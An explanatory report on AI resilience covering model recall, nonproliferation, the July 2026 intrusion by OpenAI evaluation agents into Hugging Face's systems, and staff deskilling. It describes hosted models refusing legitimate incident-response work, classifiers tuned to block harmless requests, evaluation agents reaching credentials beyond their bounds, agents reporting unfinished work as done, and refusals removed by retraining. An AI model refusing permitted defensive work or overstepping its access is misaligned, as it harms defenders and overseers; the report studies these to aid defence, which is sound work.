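The inability to recall a model is most serious for weakest-link harm, where a few copies can do as much damage as many. Suppose 10,000 organizations have downloaded a model with a serious flaw, and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks. If the flaw produces wrong medical bills, the harm falls by about 99%. If the flaw lets the model give working instructions for a biological weapon, the 100 remaining copies may be more than enough for a disaster.

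Some developers of open-weight models take precautions before release because they can't take them afterward. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured that model's ability to write exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break into a system) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. Such measures may not last, since someone with the weights can train the model further. AISI notes that further training often easily reverses a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Removing the ability to write exploits may be harder to reverse, but it could take a useful tool away from defenders.

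The same permanence helps users when the provider causes the problem. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that no provider can change or discontinue a version that people depend on. Users can also repair their own copies without waiting for the developer.

| What goes wrong | Closed model on the provider's computers | Open-weight model on the user's computers |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes the model worse | The provider restores the old version for everyone | Each user has to switch back, but can also refuse the update |
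| Someone discovers a dangerous ability | The provider can block it or withdraw the model | Nobody can remove all the copies |
| The provider goes offline | Users wait or switch to a substitute | The model keeps working |
| The provider withdraws the model or goes out of business | Users lose the model | Users keep the model |
| The provider won't fix a flaw | Users can only complain or leave | Users with enough skill can fix their own copies |

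Many users get an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. They can lose access in an outage at that company, just as they would with a closed model, though another company may be able to supply the same open-weight model.

### The argument that restriction makes failure worse

*Nonproliferation* limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI at all, so it goes further than centralized deployment. Governments can pursue it with export controls, licenses for developers or a ban on open-weight models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, such measures reduce resilience and make AI more dangerous in the long run.

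Their first argument is that restrictions would be hard to enforce. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling. Criminals can ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training needs fewer of them. Governments would therefore have to adopt increasingly strict measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the restrictions to fail anyway, for example because someone steals a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own.

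They think a society that had relied on the restriction would then be less able to respond. Fewer companies would compete, so more applications would depend on the same model and an attacker could use one weakness against all of them. Only researchers inside those few companies would have the access that much safety research requires, so fewer people could find and correct a flaw. Governments would also have paid less attention to defending the places where attacks do damage, such as hospital networks.

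In a 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan describe nonproliferation as a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons were expensive but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no comparable physical constraint on AI. If nonproliferation is the main defense, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, and they expect more damage "when the dam eventually breaks".

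They don't oppose every restriction. They call US export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, though not a very effective way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They also say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, if governments do it well. Their alternative is mostly better defenses across society, such as paying security experts to find flaws in school and power grid systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these defenses stop attacks and others limit the damage, so what they call "resilience" is partly prevention.

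Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures include more competition, open model releases and wide access to AI for defense. They concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

### Does the damage really build up behind the dam?

The parts of this argument need different kinds of evidence. If restriction takes attention away from other defenses, that is a budget trade-off, which governments could solve by funding both. The argument also claims that restriction leaves fewer people able to study a model. That loss would be a direct result of restriction, and more money would not help researchers who have no access. Governments could reduce this problem without publishing the weights by giving independent researchers supervised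 access.

The claim about concentration has some historical support. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. One weakness in Windows could affect many users, but Windows became dominant through the market, not because a government restricted its rivals.

The dam image is harder to assess. Suppose attackers could get a new hacking tool today, and hospitals could secure 50 systems a month against it. Restricting the tool for four months would let the hospitals secure 200 systems before it spreads. If they relaxed and did nothing, they would face the same tool four months later, which is no worse than facing it today.

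The damage would be greater only if the potential for harm grew while the restriction lasted. Closed models could keep improving until an attacker stole the latest one. The attacker would then gain several steps of progress at once, and defenders would have had no chance to learn from attacks with the weaker models. Hospitals could also stop maintaining defenses they already had. Kapoor and Narayanan don't measure either effect, so the greater damage is a plausible prediction rather than an observed result.

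They also weaken the contrast by acknowledging that resilience requires many agencies and organizations to work together, and that the US federal government has a poor record at this. Lifting a restriction wouldn't by itself produce the missing defenses.

Supporters of nonproliferation can accept that restrictions eventually fail and still want them. A government can monitor a handful of developers much more easily than thousands, and it knows whom to contact when something goes wrong. A few developers can also agree to stop using a dangerous training method, which would probably be impossible with thousands. Every additional group with access raises the risk of harm that a single careless or malicious user can cause.

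*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the 2025 essay, makes this point about biological weapons, arguing that AI could let anyone with a computer design a deadly pathogen, even if the AI never acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about such weapons is already widely available, and that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not an attacker uses AI. The disagreement is partly about how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory work. If AI mainly supplies knowledge, and screening catches most people who try to buy the materials, wider access to AI adds less risk.

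The reply rejects the view of AI as a normal technology but says that the conclusions about resilience and decentralization can still hold without it. Someone could want strong defenses because they expect AI to be far more disruptive than electricity. So accepting or rejecting the "normal technology" view doesn't settle whether a particular restriction is worthwhile.

### How many months does restriction buy?

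The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much time defenders have. Researchers usually measure it by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own estimates, and AISI tested hacking ability.

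| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 177 days for the best American model, Amazon Ergo |

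In AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025, the hacking gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI's later figure suggests the gap had narrowed by mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different test and a newer model, so the two figures don't form a reliable trend.

The gap also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so their lead could be longer.

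Public test scores may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* found the gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of this difference may come from faulty hosting, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to protect their questions. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

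These figures measure the delay while developers are free to publish their weights, so they don't show how much longer a ban would make it. A ban that covered only American developers would have left the 93-day gap unchanged, since the best open-weight model is Chinese. A worldwide ban might lengthen the delay, but it would need the kind of international cooperation that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unrealistic.

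A few months' delay can still help if defenders get early access to the closed models and use them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have a similar tool. Large software companies can do much of this in four months. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may need years, so the delay helps it only if someone else pays for and does the work.

The correction also has to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find the flaw, and an organization that installs updates slowly may be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

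### One Western project or several companies?

The most extreme form of central control under discussion is a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The United States and its allies would merge their leading companies' efforts, probably under government direction. Several of the main arguments about such a project concern how people would find and correct a mistake, though the debate also covers military competition and the concentration of political power.

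Supporters expect a single project to have more time to fix flaws. A company that finds a flaw in its model may hesitate to stop, because its competitors will continue. A merged project would have no Western competitor and could spend months fixing it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead over foreign rivals would provide a margin for getting safety right. This advantage could disappear if the project alarmed another country into speeding up its own.

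A single project could also be easier to secure, which matters for repair because nobody can recall a stolen model. Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project reduces that risk as long as its chance of theft stays below 23%. It would attract more determined thieves, but it could also afford much better protection. Its staff would also learn about each other's failures immediately, whereas competing companies may keep them secret.

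Opponents of a merged project point out that nobody outside it would have the knowledge and equipment to check its work. Separate companies use somewhat different methods, so one may notice a flaw that another missed. In a merged project, the same mistaken assumption could affect both the model and the tests meant to reveal its faults. Secrecy would keep out many of the academics and journalists who might otherwise notice the mistake. A government that directed the project would also have to regulate itself, and officials who had staked their reputations on it could be slow to admit a serious error.

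When several companies supply AI models, customers can also switch to another company's model if one has to be withdrawn. A single project that supplied the whole economy would be under pressure to leave a flawed model running, because switching it off would stop so many other things. Competition is only a partial solution, because models from different companies often make the same errors, and companies racing each other may all skip the same checks.

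A single project makes the most sense if the main danger is a mistake that people recognize but feel too rushed to correct, while several independent developers are more useful if the main danger is a mistake its makers don't recognize. A merged project could recover part of that benefit by giving an outside body full access to its models and the authority to stop it. The July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows why this can help, since AISI was running the test rather than the model's developer. But the test wasn't properly sealed, so an outside evaluator can also make mistakes.

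### Who can repair it if the center has failed?

An assessor can test any centralizing measure by asking who could repair a failure of the central body itself. The answer should name a particular organization rather than "the market" or "the government", because an outside repairer has to notice the problem, have the access and authority to act, and be able to work without the failed body.

It helps to imagine the central body failing in several ways, because each may need a different repairer:

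- **It stops working.** In the AWS outage, customers with a working copy in another region could restore their own services. An AI provider's customers would need another model that they had already tested on their work, and a supplier with enough capacity for them.
- **It makes a mistake and doesn't recognize it.** OpenAI withdrew its update after two days of warning signs, but it could have decided that users liked the new personality. Outside researchers can publish evidence of such a fault, though only a regulator or a court could force a provider to correct it.
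- **It recognizes the problem but won't act.** A provider may not want to withdraw a profitable model, and a government project may not want to admit failure. Someone else then needs the legal power to order a shutdown and the technical means to check that it happened.
- **It loses control of a model.** Nobody can retrieve stolen weights, so recovery depends on whoever defends the possible targets.

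If nobody else could repair a failure of the central body, the measure may still be worth adopting. A provider that very rarely fails, or whose customers can manage without it for a week, may do less harm than a group of less reliable ones. But the assessor should then count the full length of the central body's failure, without assuming that outside help would shorten it.

Keeping an open-weight model in reserve could help users recover from an outage or the withdrawal of a service. The lag between closed and open-weight models, which limits what nonproliferation can achieve, also indicates how good this substitute would be. By Raschka's measure, users who switched from the best closed model to Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 would have had a model about three months out of date, which is good enough for most routine work. A ban on open-weight models would remove this option, and any assessment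 of a ban should weigh that loss against the misuse it prevents.

The reserve also needs hardware to run on. Kimi K3, on which the newer model is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Few hospitals have hardware for that, so most would have to rent it from a cloud company, possibly the one that had just failed. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best AI within a year. One of these models running on a computer in the hospital may be a more dependable backup, even if it is a year behind.

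## Check whether safeguards block the people doing the repair

A repair team may also need a backup model when the main provider is working normally, because the provider's safeguards may block the team's requests. In 2021, Facebook's engineers lost time getting through their own company's physical security. AI models delayed Hugging Face's security team in July 2026 by refusing to read its logs.

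### Refused in the middle of an investigation

AI agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI later announced that the agents came from one of its own evaluations, but at first Hugging Face's team knew only that the attacker was automated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to a service), and had left more than 17,000 recorded events. The team had to work out what the agents had done, which credentials they had touched, and which activity was a decoy.

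Hugging Face first asked leading models that run on their providers' computers to analyze the attack logs. The logs were full of real attack commands and code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attack data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

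Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke the credentials its investigators had found, Hugging Face had already done so.

### How much did the refusals cost?

This is direct evidence that a preventive measure obstructed recovery, since the same team gave the same job to two kinds of model and only one kind did it. The measure itself caused the obstruction, because more money for the team would not have made the hosted models answer. But this is a single case, and the size of the effect is unknown. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* states that the switch delayed the response, but neither it nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives the delay in hours.

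Much of the repair also didn't depend on a model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three steps that worked: replacing credentials on a large scale, rebuilding systems from clean copies, and using AI to reconstruct the timeline. Rebuilding can also replace some analysis. Rob Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, writes for the training company SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell scattered test code from real attack tools.

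Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to switch because hosting open-weight models is its business. Cisco Talos expects that most organizations could not have switched. As a hypothetical example, suppose an intrusion takes four days to repair when the responders' AI tools work, and harm is proportional to repair time. The break-even condition then gives the share of intrusions that the safeguards must prevent to make up for the delay they cause.

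| When the hosted model refuses | Delay | Growth in recovery time | Share of intrusions the safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has a tested substitute | 1 hour | 1% | 1% |
| The team has to set up a substitute | 1 day | 25% | 20% |
| The team has to do the analysis by hand | 3 days | 75% | 43% |

Safeguards that prevent 10% of intrusions would be worthwhile in the first row and harmful in the other two. They may also prevent other kinds of misuse. But a hosted model's safeguards can only stop attackers who would have used that model, so they prevent a smaller share of intrusions as open-weight models improve.

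Hugging Face therefore had good reason to say that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own infrastructure before an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded instead that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform.

How the intrusion began counts against Sacks's argument. For the evaluation, OpenAI (2026) had made its models less likely to refuse cyber requests and had switched off the classifiers it uses in production to block high-risk activity. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee stopping it, but these safeguards might have prevented or shortened the intrusion, whose repair other safeguards delayed.

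### Why a responder looks like an attacker

A provider sees the text of a request but usually knows little about who sent it. Someone investigating malicious code has to ask how it works, and so does someone who wants to use it. The investigator can explain that the work is authorized, but an attacker can make the same claim.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to refusals. It used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 18.9% for incident response, 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a system).

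Stating that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. The students may have mentioned it mainly in riskier requests, but when the researchers removed the mention from refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model that refuses once may answer on a second try.

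A person can rephrase a refused request, but an AI agent handling an incident alone may not. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

These models are old, and providers now often add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests to the main model. The Stack quotes Anthropic's statement of June 30, 2026 that it deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless. This catches more disguised attacks but causes more false alarms. There were complaints before the Hugging Face intrusion. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* mentions a researcher whose ordinary incident-response and forensics requests to Fable 5 went to an older model instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and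 the rate for security teams could be very different.

### Verified access for defenders

With *verified access*, a provider relaxes its safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI had such a program before the intrusion but added Hugging Face only afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their programs in the following months, though they may have planned that anyway. The table compares the tiers meant for most defenders, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, and a later overview by OpenAI.

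| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Much the same |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals with a paid plan | Organizations, and adults with an eligible paid plan |
| Time to a decision | Two days (target) | No stated target |
| Security conditions | Identity check, multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Identity and trust checks; individuals need a physical security key |
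| After approval | An administrator must switch it on for enterprise and developer accounts | Off until someone switches it on |
| Remaining obstacles | Some legitimate requests still blocked | Standard safeguards stay on for the newest models |

Two days is fast for an identity check but slow for an emergency, since the agents were in Hugging Face's systems for only about four days. Customers who use Anthropic's Mythos models through a cloud company wait about five more business days for access. An outside firm that repairs its clients' systems needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic also warned, in an earlier version of its page, that it would occasionally turn down eligible applicants by mistake. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, advises teams to get approved before they need access and to practice on their own logs and alerts.

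Approval may also cover less than a team expects. When OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Blue in August, Blue removed the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't remove them from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so a team that upgrades without checking gets the standard safeguards back.

The model itself may also refuse. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. A specialized model in the stricter Red tier, open only to organizations, completed 95.0%. The test doesn't measure how well Blue works for reading logs, but a responder who has to reproduce an attack to check a repair may need Red.

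Verified access also creates risks. An intruder who takes over an approved account gets a more useful model than the public has, so the programs require strong login security. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, where the model itself misbehaves, as well as from misuse, and recommends running such models in isolated environments. Both programs normally let the provider retain data, so logs containing credentials may leave the organization.

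Providers also gain power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as helping to decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. If Hugging Face's team had relied on OpenAI for access, it would have needed permission from the company whose models had attacked it.

A provider can avoid some of these risks by giving customers the model's results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a plan in which partners' security products run the model in the background and give the customer only a specific output, such as a suggested patch. An attacker can do less with such a product, but a responder with an unusual problem can't use it for anything its designers didn't plan for.

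### A model that serves both sides

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it rarely refuses security tasks, which also makes it useful to attackers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. Users can remove the remaining refusals, as they can with other open-weight models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found in August that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. It also reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, which helps defenders if someone fixes them.

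Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 gave attackers nothing, since the weights were already public. Whether a developer should publish a stronger model is a separate question. Closed models still have an advantage. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's exploit-building test, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% with its system-level safeguards off. Defenders who can use the better model are ahead of attackers who only have the open one, but they lose this lead whenever the better model refuses their requests. Reliable verified access to closed models would weaken the defensive case for publishing stronger weights, but that case remains fairly strong while approval is slow and incomplete.

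A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would hinder defenders more than attackers, because attackers abroad could ignore it. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that such a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help. An American open-weight model might have done the job, though nobody has publicly tested one on these logs.

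Organizations that want a substitute have several options, most of which Cisco Talos describes:

| Substitute | What it needs beforehand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the organization's own machines | Specialized staff, and hardware that can take months to buy | The model may be weaker than the hosted one |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | A contract for dedicated capacity | Shared machines may bring back filters and expose data |
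| Automatic rerouting of refused requests to a second model | Tests on both models | The second model may interpret a request differently |
| A model shared by a whole industry | Agreement on funding and rules | An attack on the whole industry makes everyone need it at once |

### An emergency-access test

Lee advises that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This advice also applies to door locks, spending limits and any other safeguard that a repair team has to get past, and an organization can test them all in the same way.

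1. **Pick a few serious failures and name the people who would repair each one.** Include outside contractors, whose approval may be separate, and whoever is on duty at night.
2. **List what those people need.** This covers tools (including AI models), permissions to enter buildings or change systems, and data such as logs, backups and recovery keys. Next to each item, write which safeguard could block it and who can lift the block.
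3. **Run the repair with realistic material.** Use records from a past attack, after replacing any passwords that still work. Harmless samples can mislead. The models in the student competition refused no log-analysis requests at all, yet log analysis is what the hosted models refused at Hugging Face. Agree on the test with the provider first, because a flood of attack code could get the account suspended.
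4. **Count the refusals and the hours they cost.** Check the work of AI agents directly, since an agent may skip a step without reporting it. Thirty requests without a refusal are still compatible with a true refusal rate of about 10%.
5. **Switch off the main tool and use the substitute.** Time the switch, and give the substitute an old incident whose answer the team already knows. A model that accepts every request but misreads the logs could send the repair in the wrong direction.
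6. **Try to misuse the emergency route.** Ask a colleague without authorization to get in the same way. If it works, add a second approver, an automatic expiry or a record of each use, and then time the repair again.
7. **Repeat the test after every change of model, provider policy or staff.** An approval that worked in August may not cover the model the team uses in December.

Before the test, the organization should decide how much delay it can accept. If a hospital can manage for six hours without its records and a normal repair takes four, the safeguards and the switch to a substitute can together add at most two hours.

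## Check whether people can still work without the AI

Some repairs take days even when nothing blocks the people doing them. Until the AI is fixed, patients get their appointments only if the hospital's staff can schedule them without it. The staff could probably do this when the hospital bought the system. Five years later, some will be out of practice, and those who joined since may never have done it. The more reliable the AI has been, the fewer chances they will have had to learn.

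### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. When designers regard the human operator as unreliable, they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the machine improves.

A practiced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions. Without practice, operators get worse at judging when to act and how hard to push. They overshoot, correct, and can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. They mostly take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when lack of practice has left them with less. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30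 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that.

Watching is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She drew on research on skill and attention, and did not compare the same operators before and after automation.

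### Nineteen doctors in Poland

A colonoscopy study did make that comparison. During the procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancer, so hospitals track this share, called the *adenoma detection rate*.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

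| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means that the doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of *advanced* adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

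Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many of the studied colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed in ways the records don't show. Detection fell most at the two centers that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

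Even if the AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### What happens after the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the effect lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

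For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward, with no significant change at any stage. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their share afterward was 36.3%, but some of them did few colonoscopies in that phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, it was about the same as at the start.

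The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI didn't decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

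The Polish study measured doctors working without AI while they still used it on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any decline might disappear once the AI is gone. The start of an outage is more like the Polish situation, because staff were using the AI until it failed. If the Polish result is right and the decline is temporary, staff would perform worst in the first days, when a backlog and confusion are also most likely.

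### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Practice can't refresh a skill that new staff never had. In a randomized trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI assistance and some without. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group also understood the concepts less well, was worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not work significantly faster.

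According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the high scorers among those who used AI asked the AI conceptual questions or asked for explanations along with the code, while the low scorers had it do the whole task or relied on it to debug. The trial tested people soon after they first encountered a new tool, so it doesn't show how they would perform after a year of work.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) is a small counterexample from medicine. It found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. But the AI may also have helped, since pointing at a polyp gives the trainee an example to learn from. That benefit may not carry over to programming if the AI writes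 the whole program and leaves the trainee nothing to do.

Work done by an AI doesn't seem much harder for people to take over than work done by other people. In an experiment by Borg (2025), developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and other developers then extended the code without AI. Among the 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, code written with AI did not take significantly longer to extend, and the extended code was no worse. This might not hold for a large system that AI agents have built over several years.

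The two problems develop at different speeds. If people work for 30 years and an employer stops training anyone to do the job by hand, about two-thirds of the staff will still have learned the manual method ten years later. Drills that include older staff could go well for a long time while the share of staff who know the manual method shrinks.

### Is the fallback real?

Many organizations name human staff as their backup. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that this counts only if the manual route has staff who remain competent to work without the AI and who use it often enough to keep it viable. If the organization has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". The paper sorts AI systems by what would happen without them:

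- **Substitutable:** another model or provider can take over with acceptable effort.
- **Degradable:** the service can continue in a reduced form, such as manual work or a simple set of rules.
- **Irreducible:** the service stops.

A system can move down this list without anyone deciding to move it. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customer questions and keeps a call center that can handle them all. The assistant works well, so the bank is tempted to shrink the call center. In another, a bank replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then decommissions the rules.

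These examples are invented, and Shelby did not survey firms, so we don't know how common fictional fallbacks are. British financial regulators could find out by asking firms when they last ran each important service without its AI, and what happened. They already require firms to set a limit on how long each of these services may be disrupted, and to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios.

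Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running the power grids and communications networks it depends on. After a large blackout, engineers may therefore have to restart the grid without the AI that normally helps them manage it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene or reverse course, and they want operators to act now, before changes become too costly. A control room with experienced staff can maintain a manual procedure fairly cheaply, but one that has lost them would have to hire people and reinvent the procedure.

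### Wrong answers from a working service

A fallback also does no good if nobody knows when it is needed. Most monitoring checks whether a service responds. Shelby describes a lender that moves into a new group of customers, for whom its credit model is badly calibrated. The model scores every application on time and every availability measure looks normal, but more and more of the decisions are wrong. Because the service never goes down, nobody starts the recovery.

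Bainbridge noticed something similar in industrial control. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Two teams can also each leave responsibility for correctness to the other. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, says that giving the right answer matters for every system but is usually not the reliability engineers' responsibility.

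Most of the recovery time can pass before anyone detects the failure. If a credit model gives bad scores for 60 days before anyone notices, and the lender then needs one day to switch to manual decisions, the recovery time is 61 days. Practicing the switch until it takes half a day would only reduce that to 60.5 days.

Regular checks help staff notice a fault sooner. Suppose the model normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, and a fault raises this to 10%. Each week, staff decide 50 recent cases themselves before seeing the model's answers, and they investigate if the model got four or more wrong. They would have a 75% chance of catching the fault in the first week and a 94% chance of catching it within two. False alarms would occur about once a year. The cases must be recent because a fixed test set drawn from the lender's old customers would miss a fault that affects only new customers. The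 check also gives staff regular practice at making the decisions themselves.

After the repair, the lender still has to confirm that the model is working correctly again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* recommends separate recovery targets for getting a service back online and for restoring trust in its output.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Doing this with an AI means losing whatever it would have added in that time. In the Polish figures, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI on than off, and Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of randomized trials that found a gain of 8.1 points. A clinic that switches the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients would therefore miss adenomas in roughly three to eight more of those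 100. The clinic could avoid this harm and still give doctors practice by letting the doctor look first and the AI check afterward.

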